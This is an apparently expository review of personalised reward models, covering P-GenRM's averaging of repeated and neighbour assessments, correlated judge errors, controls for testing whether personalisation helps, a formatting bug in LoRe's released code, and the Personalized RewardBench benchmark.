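The main advantage of text is that users can notice such mistakes. If a summary wrongly includes "prefers brief answers", the user can delete that phrase. Making the same correction to numerical weights may take many comparisons. In the shrinkage example, reversing one weight took eleven.

Nam and colleagues propose letting users read and edit their summaries, but did not test this. Editing would suit PLUS and SynthesizeMe because they reuse the same text for every prompt. P-GenRM writes a new rubric each time, so a correction to one rubric would not carry over to the next prompt. The developer could instead save the correction as a stated preference, which P-GenRM can take as an input.

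A correction also has to change the scores in the way the user intends. The test with birds and rabbits shows that a reward model can respond to the content of a summary when the preference is simple. For new PRISM users, however, a reward model given their own attribute ratings scored 62.3%, slightly below the shared model's 62.9%. Before offering users an editable description, a developer could change one sentence at a time and measure whether the scores move in the expected direction.

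## Sampling more assessments and adding those of similar users

P-GenRM writes a new persona and rubric each time it scores a response, and these can differ even for the same user and prompt. One assessment might give brevity a weight of 30 and the next a weight of 10. This makes a single score less reliable, but a developer can reduce the variation by collecting several assessments and averaging their scores. Researchers call this test-time scaling. It does nothing for an ordinary reward model, which gives the same score every time. (Sampling more responses and keeping the best one is a different technique, and its benefit depends, according to *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), on how closely the reward model's scores correlate with the user's true preferences.)

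### Gains from repeated assessments

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) presents a shared reward model designed for repeated sampling. Its method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, trains a language model to write principles suited to the prompt, critique the responses, and then score each one from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the reward for an assessment is 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. When scoring, the model writes several sets of principles and critiques for the same responses and adds up the scores. This can also break ties, since two responses that both score 7 in one assessment might total 29 and 27 after four.

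Two newer shared models show similar gains. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained a four-billion-parameter model that writes its criteria from the prompt before reading any response. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, tested Rubric-RM, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes an assessment against a given rubric and picks the better response. Rubric-RM takes a majority vote instead of averaging scores. Each row of the table averages a different set of benchmarks, so the rows are not comparable.

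| Reward model | One assessment | Several assessments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 67.9% | 70.6% with 8, 71.0% with 32 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.4% | 79.2% with 2, 80.2% with 4 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 65.0% | 68.1% with 5 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. DeepSeek's 67.9% comes from a randomly sampled assessment. A single assessment scored 69.9% when the model always chose the most likely next word. Compared with that score, eight samples added only 0.7 points and 32 added 1.1. For Rubric-RM, more than half of the average gain came from one of the eight benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.0%.

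Sampling more assessments helps CE-RM partly by breaking ties. Its scores move in half-point steps, so two responses often get the same score. Using four assessments added 2.6 to 5.3 points on the three benchmarks that make no allowance for ties, and 1.0 and 1.7 points on the other two. P-GenRM probably has less to gain from breaking ties, because its scores are weighted averages over several criteria and should tie less often.

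Liu and colleagues gained more by filtering the assessments than by collecting many more. They trained a second model to predict whether an assessment was correct and kept only the half that model rated highest. With 32 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8%.

### Errors that every sample shares

Averaging removes errors that differ from one sample to the next, but not an error that all the samples share. Let s² be the variance of the error in one assessment and r the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average of m assessments combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

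$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big[m s^2 + m(m-1)\,r s^2\Big] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, sixteen assessments leave 1/16 of the variance, or 6%. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5, they leave 53%, and no number of assessments can bring it below 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of samples. For m samples this is m/(1 + (m − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.5, sixteen assessments reduce the variance only as much as 1.9 independent ones would.

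Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to panels of judges whose lasting biases are correlated but whose momentary errors are not. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while the momentary error in their average is 0.29 times one judge's. The panel's verdicts are therefore much more consistent than a single judge's but almost as biased.

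Assessments from a personalised reward model can also share errors because they all rely on the same few user choices. If a user's three chosen responses all happened to be short, P-GenRM may infer in most of its assessments that the user prefers short responses. Averaging a hundred assessments would make that inference more stable, but no more likely to be correct.

It does help that P-GenRM writes a new rubric for each assessment. Hu and colleagues measured how much CE-RM's scores for a response varied across four samples. The variance was 0.18 when all four used the same criteria and 0.44 when the model wrote new criteria each time, so differences between criteria accounted for about 59% of the variation. If a developer fixed the rubric and resampled only the scores, averaging could not reduce that part. (These figures measure how much the scores vary, not how far they are from people's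 judgements.)

Extra samples can also make particular predictions worse. Suppose each assessment has a 60% chance of favouring the right response for two-thirds of comparisons, and a 40% chance for the rest. A single assessment is right 53% of the time overall. A majority vote of fifteen is right 79% of the time on the first kind of comparison and 21% on the second, which averages to 60%. Adding more votes would raise that average towards a limit of 67%, because the majority increasingly matches whichever response the model usually favours.

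A judge's mistakes can be very highly correlated across repeated samples. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge repeatedly on a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons and found that the correlation between its mistakes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. *RRC* (2026) reports that accuracy kept rising with the number of votes from its generative reward models, but by less and less.

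### How P-GenRM adds similar users

P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, also samples assessments based on other people's choices. It first writes m assessments from the user's own three past comparisons. It then embeds its description of the user, finds the nearest of its 50 prototypes, and picks the n users in that group whose descriptions are most similar. For each of these neighbours, it scores the same responses again as though the neighbour's past choices were the user's. The final score for a response y is the sum of two averages:

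$$S(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}}(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{neighbour}}(y)$$

For example, with four assessments from the user's own history and two from neighbours:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the user's history | 7, 8, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 7, 6 |
| Average | 7 | 6.25 |
| Scores from neighbours' histories | 5, 6 | 8, 7 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 |
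| Sum of the averages | 12.5 | 13.75 |

Response B wins, although the user's own choices favour A. This result is correct if the user answered carelessly and has similar taste to the neighbours. If the user's taste differs from theirs, adding their assessments has made a correct prediction wrong.

This formula gives the neighbours half the weight, however many there are. In the example, A would win only if the user's own average had more than 73% of the weight. Shrinkage would give the user's own evidence more weight as more of it was collected, but P-GenRM's weights stay equal whether the user's choices are consistent or contradictory.

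Neighbours' assessments can reduce errors that resampling cannot, because they are based on different choices. But their errors are not independent of those in the user's own assessments, because the same language model judges the responses. If it overrates confident writing, it will do so in every assessment. P-GenRM also picks the neighbours by comparing them with its own description of the user. If it wrongly describes someone as preferring short responses, it will pick neighbours who prefer them, and their assessments will reinforce the mistake.

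Even different models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, then combined their votes. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

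### What the neighbours add at equal cost

Zhang and colleagues tested ten settings with the eight-billion-parameter P-GenRM. The figures after ± are standard errors over five runs.

| Own assessments | Neighbours' assessments | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.68 ± 1.85% | 65.32 ± 0.56% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.61 ± 1.54% | 65.79 ± 0.68% |
| 4 | 4 | 73.66 ± 1.39% | 66.20 ± 0.75% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.87 ± 1.69% | 66.66 ± 0.82% |
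| 8 | 4 | 74.30 ± 1.60% | 67.54 ± 0.58% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.89 ± 1.75% | 67.44 ± 0.84% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.59 ± 1.64% | 67.65 ± 0.66% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.92 ± 1.70% | 68.06 ± 0.69% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.90 ± 1.54% | 57.65 ± 0.86% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.59 ± 1.61% | 64.61 ± 0.72% |

The best setting, with sixteen of the user's own assessments and eight from neighbours, gained 3.2 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.7 on PRISM. If the errors are independent, the standard errors of these gains are 2.5 and 0.9 points, so only the PRISM gain is clearly more than chance. Most of the gain on each dataset does not require neighbours, since 32 of the user's own assessments alone gained 2.9 and 2.3 points. The gains are also likely to be partly luck because this setting was the best of ten noisy results. Arbuzov traces this effect, the winner's curse, through auctions and model selection.

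According to the variance formula, eight samples should remove 90% as much variance as 32 do, whatever the correlation. DeepSeek's model fits this well, with eight samples providing 2.7 of the 3.1 points gained from 32. P-GenRM's gains from the user's own assessments came mostly after the first eight samples, which provided only 0.5 of 2.3 points on PRISM and 0.9 of 2.9 on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy need not track variance exactly, but the size of these later gains suggests that chance affected some of the figures.

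The fairest way to measure what neighbours add is to compare settings with the same total number of assessments. For the three such pairs above, the next table gives the change in accuracy, with its standard error, when half of the assessments come from neighbours.

| Total assessments | Change on Chatbot Arena | Change on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.05 ± 2.1 points | +0.41 ± 1.0 points |
| 16 | +1.02 ± 2.4 points | +0.78 ± 1.2 points |
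| 32 | −3.00 ± 2.3 points | −3.04 ± 1.0 points |

With 8 or 16 assessments in total, accuracy was higher when some came from neighbours, but no difference was larger than its standard error. With 32, taking half from neighbours lowered accuracy by about three points on both datasets, and on PRISM the loss was about three times its standard error. A more sensitive test would run both settings on the same comparisons and count how often only one of them was right. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 16 of the user's own assessments plus 8 from neighbours gave higher accuracy than 32 of the user's own, with fewer assessments in total. The gain was only 0.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.4 on PRISM, also within the standard errors.

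Neighbours' histories are a poor substitute for the user's own. With eight neighbours alone, the model scored 5.8 points lower on Chatbot Arena than with a single assessment from the user, and 7.7 points lower on PRISM. On PRISM it also scored below the shared reward model, which reached 63.27%. Zhang and colleagues expect neighbours to be most useful when a user has given little feedback. For a user with no past choices, though, the shared model would be the better option.

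Weak predictions from neighbours can add only a little, as a simple calculation shows. It assumes that errors in the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses are normally distributed, with the same spread for the user's own average and the neighbours' average. On PRISM, predictions from sixteen of the user's own assessments are right 66.7% of the time, and those from eight neighbours 57.7%. Adding the two averages would give 67.0% if their errors were independent, but 66.3% if the errors had a correlation of only 0.1, which is slightly worse than using the user's own assessments alone. The reported 68.06% is above both calculated figures but within about two and a half standard errors of the lower one. If neighbours disagree with one another, their average gap will be smaller and they will influence the result less than this calculation assumes.

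The same calculation suggests that, if errors are independent, giving about 70% of the weight to the user's own average rather than using equal weights would raise accuracy to 68.1%. A developer could choose the weight using validation data, but the published tests do not vary it.

The result with sixteen neighbours is harder to explain. Doubling the number from eight lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.5 on PRISM, leaving it slightly below the accuracy of a single assessment of the user's own. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are very specific to each user. But the neighbours have half the weight in both settings, so adding more of them did not reduce the weight of the user's own assessments. To explain the drop, the ninth to sixteenth neighbours would have to be far less useful than the first eight. This is possible, particularly on Chatbot Arena,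 which has only 131 users, but a drop this sharp makes it risky to use the method without first testing the number of neighbours.

### The number of prototypes

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes, using eight own assessments and four from neighbours.

| Prototypes | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.68 ± 1.85% | 65.32 ± 0.56% |
| 25 | 73.23 ± 1.69% | 66.29 ± 0.75% |
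| 50 | 74.30 ± 1.60% | 67.54 ± 0.58% |
| 100 | 73.69 ± 1.59% | 67.28 ± 0.68% |
| 125 | 73.45 ± 1.74% | 67.19 ± 0.84% |

The paper cites the rise from 0 to 50 prototypes as evidence that prototypes help. However, the row for 0 prototypes is identical to the result for a single assessment, including the standard errors. The other rows use twelve assessments, so the rises of 1.6 and 2.2 points combine the effects of neighbours and repeated sampling.

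With eight of the user's own assessments and no neighbours, the scores were 73.61% on Chatbot Arena and 65.79% on PRISM. Adding four neighbours from 50 prototypes raised them by 0.7 points (standard error 2.2) and 1.8 points (standard error 0.9) respectively. The PRISM result is the paper's best evidence that neighbours help, but it compares twelve assessments with eight, so the gain may come from having more assessments. Compared with using sixteen of the user's own assessments, the gain on PRISM falls to 0.9 points (standard error 1.0).

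The choice of 50 prototypes is also uncertain, because accuracy with 25, 50, 100 and 125 prototypes differs by at most 1.3 points on either dataset. A control that drew the four neighbours at random from all users would show whether similarity matters.

### Running time

Scoring the Chatbot Arena test set on eight A100 graphics processors took 14 minutes 16 seconds with one assessment per user and prompt. It took 18 minutes 22 seconds with eight of the user's own assessments and four from similar users, and 23 minutes 5 seconds with sixteen and eight. The largest setting therefore took 62% longer than the smallest for 24 times as many assessments.

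Zhang and colleagues explain that much of the time is spent processing the long prompt, which contains three past comparisons, and that the model does this once and reuses the result for every sample. It can do so only for the user's own assessments, because each neighbour has a different history and needs a separate prompt. With sixteen own assessments and eight neighbours, the model processes nine histories instead of one. Equal numbers of assessments therefore don't take quite the same time, and 32 own assessments might even be faster. The paper gives no running time for that setting.

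Elapsed time also depends on how busy the processors are. Extra samples add little time when idle processors can generate them, but a developer serving many users at once may have no idle processors. The paper's timings include a fine-tuned SynthesizeMe model of the same size, at 24 minutes 10 seconds, but not an ordinary shared reward model, which writes no text and would need the least computation.

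Writing out each assessment accounts for most of the added computing time. Yuan and colleagues reduced it by training a model to reason in a short sequence of numerical vectors instead of words. With five votes, their model scored 69.0%, compared with 68.1% for Rubric-RM, and took between a sixth and a seventh of the time. A separate model can reconstruct a written assessment from the vectors. They tested only shared preferences. For a user checking a personal rubric, a reconstruction would be less direct than the text P-GenRM writes.

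### The test on LaMP-QA

Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA to test whether P-GenRM works for new users on an unfamiliar dataset. They trained it only on PersonalRewardBench, then gave it three past interactions from each LaMP-QA user. P-GenRM combined eight assessments for the user with four from similar users. For the other reward models, they averaged eight repeated scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two of the three models that scored the LaMP-QA answers against the rubrics, had also written some of the answers. For each of the dataset's three subjects, the researchers ranked the six models that wrote answers by these scores and checked how closely each reward model reproduced the ranking.

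They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model i, then for six models

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{6(6^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{35}$$

The sum of squared differences is always even, so the correlation can change only in steps of 2/35, or 0.057.

| Reward model | Arts | Personal life | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
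| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |
| SynthesizeMe 8B | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| P-GenRM 8B, with neighbours | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

P-GenRM's average is 0.019 higher than Qwen3-235B's, although Qwen3-235B is a much larger model. P-GenRM was one step ahead on both personal life and society and one step behind on arts, so its average lead is one step divided by the three domains. Its best result, 0.714, is not strong evidence of agreement, because a random ranking of six models would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

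The test would reveal little about personalisation even if a larger sample of answering models made the ranking more precise, because each ranking combines the answers to many users' questions. A reward model could reproduce it by recognising which language models generally write better answers, without distinguishing one user's needs from another's. Comparing the answers to each question separately would be more informative, and 2,830 questions would provide enough data. The test also omits P-GenRM with a single assessment, so it cannot show whether extra samples or neighbours helped new users.

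## Testing whether the personal part improves prediction

A personalised reward model can be more accurate than the model it was built on even when personalisation contributes nothing. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues trained one that was three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model that supplied its embeddings. When they removed everything specific to individual users, the whole gain remained. The model had learned preferences common to the dataset's users, which a shared reward model can learn too.

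Four controls help separate this kind of gain from a personal one. The simplest is a shared model fitted to the same comparisons with the same embeddings. Cai and colleagues found that the pretrained model scored 59.5% on PRISM and a shared model fitted to the data scored 64.4%. A method compared only with the pretrained model could therefore gain almost five points without any personalisation.

Another control keeps the trained personalised model but switches off its personal part, for example by giving every user the average weights. This control is stricter because training on individual users may also improve the features that all users share. If a model takes a written history as input, deleting the history may lower accuracy only because the model was never trained on prompts without one. A fairer comparison is with a second model trained without histories.

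Researchers can also swap in another user's weights or history. If accuracy stays the same, the personal part contains nothing useful that is specific to the user. A drop does not prove that the personal part helps. For example, a model might score 64% with the user's own history, 58% with a stranger's and 65% with none. The history affects this model's predictions, but the model would do better without it.

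If the personal part of a reward model does not improve prediction, either the users hardly differ or the method cannot detect how they differ. Researchers can find out which by building a known preference into simulated or altered data and checking whether the method recovers it.

All four controls require test comparisons whose outcomes can't be inferred from the training comparisons alone. PRISM's comparisons overlap, so a model trained on a user's preferences for A over B and B over C can predict a preference for A over C without learning anything that applies to other responses. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole conversation turns.

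### Separating shared and personal weights

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, starts from the same weighted sum of reward features as LoRe but splits each user's weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y) = (\bar w + \delta_u)^\top V e(x,y)$$

As before, V converts the embedding into K features. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user u's deviation from them. Both can be negative. Suppose $\bar w$ = (0.6, 0.3) and $\delta_u$ = (−0.2, 0.4), so the user's own weights are (0.4, 0.7). If two responses differ by (3, −3) on the features, the shared weights give a score gap of 0.9 in favour of the first response. The user's own weights give a gap of −0.9, which predicts that this user prefers the second.

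Training fits V, the shared weights and all the deviations together by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{u}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_u}\log\sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+)-r_u(x,y^-)\big)+\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V^\top\bar w\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_{u}\lVert V^\top\delta_u\rVert^2$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the total number of comparisons and N is the number of users. The last term pulls each user towards the shared reward, much as shrinkage does. Once training is complete, setting every deviation to zero gives a shared model with the same features, which is exactly the control that switches off the personal part.

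Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to English-language data from 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, using between 1 and 20 features. The pretrained model scored 63.97%, and Reward Basis Decomposition scored about 3.0 points more. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. (The paper also gives −0.07 as the effect of including the deviations, so it is unclear which version was ahead, but the difference is within the noise either way.)

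The personal part made no measurable difference at any of nine strengths of the penalty on deviations, including zero, so the result does not seem to come from the penalty suppressing real differences. The personal part also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of data from each user does not seem to explain the result either. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than the fitted reward of another user chosen at random.

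To test the model on new users, the researchers fitted it to 140 people, froze the features and shared weights, and then fitted only the deviation for each of the other 60. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared weights only | With a fitted deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.64% | 65.40% | −1.24 ± 1.29 points |
| 10 | 66.64% | 65.50% | −1.14 ± 0.97 points |
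| 25 | 66.64% | 66.30% | −0.34 ± 0.36 points |
| 50 | 66.64% | 66.11% | −0.53 ± 0.34 points |

Three runs are too few to show that adapting is harmful, but there is no sign that it helps. Before these new users had answered any questions, the shared weights alone beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points, about as much as for users in the training data.

The shared preferences were consistent within Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 users into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The reward fitted to the first half predicted the second half's choices with 66.97% accuracy, compared with 67.17% for the reward fitted to the second half. But a shared reward fitted to PRISM was only 59.84% accurate on Community Alignment. In the same test, the pretrained model scored 63.64% and a reward fitted to Community Alignment scored 70.50%. The shared model in the first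 control therefore has to be fitted to the same dataset.

### Recovering planted preferences

The first planted test used 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. They all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had judged only responses written to suit them, a shared model could have succeeded by learning to recognise tailored responses.

On one split of the data, a single reward fitted to everyone scored 52.2%, while rewards fitted to each user scored 91.1%. Replacing a user's reward with another user's lowered the score by 33 points on that split and by an average of 40 points over four splits. With real users, the drop was about zero.

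These simulated users also provided a test of signed weights. With one feature, Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89.0%. LoRe, which then gives everyone the same reward, scored 50.9%, no better than guessing. With two features LoRe reached 88.8%. If the second feature is the negative of the first, f, then LoRe's weights a and 1 − a give a reward of

$$a f + (1-a)(-f) = (2a-1)f$$

A user with a = 0.9 gets 0.8f and a user with a = 0.1 gets −0.8f, so the second feature has the same effect as a negative weight. The experiment supports the earlier argument that LoRe needs only one extra feature to make up for its restriction, at least when training produces features that oppose each other.

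The same result suggests that the planted preferences were easy to find. One signed number per user was enough to reach 89% accuracy, so most of the disagreement among the 60 users must have been along a single dimension, although the researchers had built it from ten concepts.

The second planted test altered real PRISM embeddings. The researchers chose a direction in the embedding space and removed the differences between chosen and rejected responses along it. They then added artificial differences, so that one group of users appeared to prefer responses further along the direction and another group appeared to prefer responses less far along it. The table gives results for a random direction with 15 pairs from each user. The strength of the added signal is measured relative to the median distance between the embeddings of a chosen and a rejected response.

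| Strength of added signal | One reward for everyone | User's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 89.8% |

Directions for confidence and fluency gave similar results. So 15 pairs were enough to detect a strong preference in realistic embeddings. Without an added signal, fitting each user separately made predictions worse.

Even the weaker signal was large. If the difference between two embeddings were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical size in any one direction would be 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. A signal of 0.5 is 32 times that. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but a subtle preference could be much weaker than the signals planted in the test. Trying strengths between 0 and 0.5 would show where the method starts to fail.

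### Limits of the null result

Eldagla and colleagues state that their null result shows only what the method can recover from these embeddings and data, not that users lack individual preferences. They do not rule out preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or that the embeddings represent differently. Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction, and all the experiments used embeddings from a single pretrained model.

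The pretrained model was trained to predict what people generally prefer, so its embeddings may have lost details that matter only to a few people, as Barreto and colleagues argued of their own shared model. A user's deviation is also the same for every prompt, so it can miss preferences that change with the situation.

The test could also have missed a small gain. The Community Alignment test set has 9,010 pairs. If the personal part changed the prediction for 5% of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be √(0.05/9,010), or 0.24 points. The actual error would be somewhat larger because pairs from the same user are not independent. A true gain of a few tenths of a point would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero, and the null result is compatible with the half-point gain that Meta Reward Modeling showed on PRISM with matched embeddings.

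### The fault in LoRe's code

While preparing their comparison with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so converting them into the model's input format added brackets and quotation marks to only the rejected responses. A model could therefore identify the rejected response from its punctuation alone, in both the training and test data.

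LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98% when the two responses were formatted differently. After the researchers formatted them identically, it fell to about 59%, the same as the pretrained model's. The paper does not name the dataset for these figures, but 59% matches the pretrained model's accuracy on PRISM. The researchers also removed the 151 turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected responses.

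They also corrected a second fault in LoRe's code. An optional penalty is meant to keep the learned features close to the pretrained model's own reward direction, but the code loaded the pretrained model without its scoring layer and took a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer instead. The penalty therefore pulled the features towards an arbitrary direction. The code also used that column as the pretrained baseline.

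An accuracy of 98% should itself raise suspicion, because real people are much less consistent than that when they repeat a comparison.

It is less clear how the formatting fault affected the original paper. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe on PRISM, well short of 98%, and 62.5% for a shared model. Punctuation would have helped the shared model just as much, so the fault as it appears in the released code does not obviously explain a gap between the two. Eldagla and colleagues report that, in private correspondence, Bose and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing problem. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or revised figures.

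Until they do, later refits are a better guide to LoRe's accuracy on PRISM. LoRe trailed a shared model slightly in Lee and colleagues' refit and by 1.4 points in Cai and colleagues'. Using the corrected code, Eldagla and colleagues found LoRe 6.2 points behind their own method on Community Alignment. Their method did just as well with its deviations removed, so the gap reflects less overfitting in the shared part and is not evidence about personalisation.

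### The same methods in different papers

Three papers tested several of the same methods on Reddit TLDR with the same basic design. Each trained on 100 comparisons from each of 20 annotators, then adapted to 20 new annotators using 50 comparisons from each. The table gives accuracy for the new annotators, with the gain over that paper's shared model in brackets.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | *PerSPL* |
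|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 60.0% | 67.8% | 64.3% |
| GPO | Not tested | 68.0% (+0.2) | 64.6% (+0.3) |
| VPL | 62.1% (+2.1) | 67.7% (−0.1) | 56.9% (−7.4) |
| PAL | 64.9% (+4.9) | 65.9% (−1.9) | 56.4% (−7.9) |
| LoRe | 66.2% (+6.2) | 68.6% (+0.8) | 68.4% (+4.1) |

PAL ranges from almost five points ahead to eight points behind. Much of this variation is unrelated to how well each method represents individuals. In *PerSPL*, VPL and PAL ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M (350 million parameters) because their released code uses those models, while the other methods used embeddings from a model with eight billion parameters. With the smaller models, VPL scored 61.9% and PAL 58.4% on Chatbot Arena, against 78.1% for the shared model. Bose and colleagues gave both methods the larger model's embeddings, which makes their comparison fairer.

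The shared model's accuracy also varies by almost eight points. In the *PerSPL* experiments it scored 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points over five runs, against 64.6% for the pretrained model it started from. On users simulated from *HelpSteer2*'s attribute ratings, it was 4.2 points below the pretrained model. Fitting the shared model evidently went badly, so any method that avoided the same problem would appear to gain from personalisation. Meta Reward Modeling, for instance, had nearly the same accuracy in both 2026 papers when it used the newer embeddings, but its lead over the shared model was 1.8 points in one and 5.5 in the other.

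A developer can guard against this by checking that the shared model at least outperforms its pretrained starting point. They can also train the shared model with the personalised method's code, using a single feature and no personal weights, so that it gets the same optimiser and tuning.

Cai and colleagues made the most consistent comparison, in which the shared model did well and most methods used the same embeddings. The four older methods in their table ranged from 1.9 points below the shared model to 0.8 above it. *PerSPL*'s results on Chatbot Arena are similar if VPL and PAL are excluded, with GPO 0.4 points below the shared model and LoRe 0.3 above. Only *PerSPL* itself had a sizeable lead over the shared model, 2.9 points, tested on 19 new users in each run.

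Results are more favourable with simulated users. In the *PerSPL* experiments, LoRe beat the shared model by 5.0 points on PersonalLLM and by 6.9 on the users simulated from *HelpSteer2*, where it beat the pretrained model by only 2.7. Both sets of simulated users fit LoRe's assumptions by design.

### P-GenRM's gain on PRISM

P-GenRM's 2.1-point lead over a shared model on PRISM is the strongest apparent exception to the null result among results on real users. Both findings could be right, for several reasons.

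P-GenRM's test used the filtered comparisons of PersonalRewardBench, while Eldagla and colleagues used data from 1,029 PRISM users without that filter. If personal taste decides 10% of ordinary comparisons and 20% of filtered ones, a personalised model that is ten percentage points more accurate on only the comparisons taste decides would gain one point overall on the ordinary data and two on the filtered data.

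P-GenRM takes the text of a user's past choices as input, so it could connect an earlier question about faith with a new one about grief. By contrast, Reward Basis Decomposition can only reweight features that are linear in a frozen embedding.

P-GenRM may also have had more information than Reward Basis Decomposition. Its training used the preferences and attribute ratings that PRISM participants had stated, and any of these that reached the model at test time would have given it an advantage. Using stated preferences is still personalisation, but a gain that came from them would not show that three comparisons are enough.

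The remaining explanation involves no personalisation. Learning from o3's written assessments could have made P-GenRM a better judge for every user.

One published result resembles a test with swapped histories. P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM fell by 7.7 points when it used only the histories of similar users, so its predictions depend on whose history it is given. But its accuracy was then well below the shared model's, so other people's histories may simply have made its predictions worse. The drop does not show that the user's own history was better than none.

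The deciding control would be a second P-GenRM trained the same way but with all user information removed, including from o3's example assessments. Researchers would test both versions on the same PRISM comparisons and count those that only one version got right. If the version without user information did as well as the original, the gain would come from learning to judge responses well in general. If it did only as well as the shared model, the user information would account for the gain. Running Reward Basis Decomposition on the filtered comparisons would show separately how much the choice of data matters.

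### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to build a test in which only personal preference separates the two responses. They used LaMP-QA's 2,830 questions, each from a different user, and the accompanying rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote both responses to each question with access to the user's profile, which consists of up to ten relevant earlier posts. Its instructions listed the rubric's points as things the user expected for the chosen response, and as things to avoid for the rejected one.

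Five annotators divided the responses among themselves and scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers had problematic responses rewritten for 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second. The table gives the range of average scores across the benchmark's three subjects.

| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
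| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Coverage of the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

As intended, the chosen and rejected responses differed far more on the rubric than on anything else. But the rejected responses were also less helpful in general, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, so a model could often pick the right one without knowing anything about the user. The annotators, who were not the users, checked whether a response covered the rubric, not whether the user would prefer it.

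One of the paper's examples shows the problem. A student who is bored with their PhD asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen response recommends a frank conversation and suggests how to approach it. The rejected response advises changing the research topic and never addresses whether to tell the supervisor. Most people would prefer the chosen response because it answers the question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal rubrics partly overlap with general ideas of a good answer.

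This overlap affects the benchmark's headline result. The best score was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It averaged about 75% over all three subjects. In this test the models saw only the question and the two responses, without the user's profile, so they could not personalise their judgements. The score measures how often a model that knows nothing about a user prefers the response written for that user. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the responses, so it may favour the points it would normally include, some of which the rejected responses had to leave out.

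When Gemini 3 Flash received the actual rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent with the rubrics. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that a model cannot infer from the responses alone. Knowing the user could close at most this gap, since a profile may not reveal everything in the rubric for a new question.

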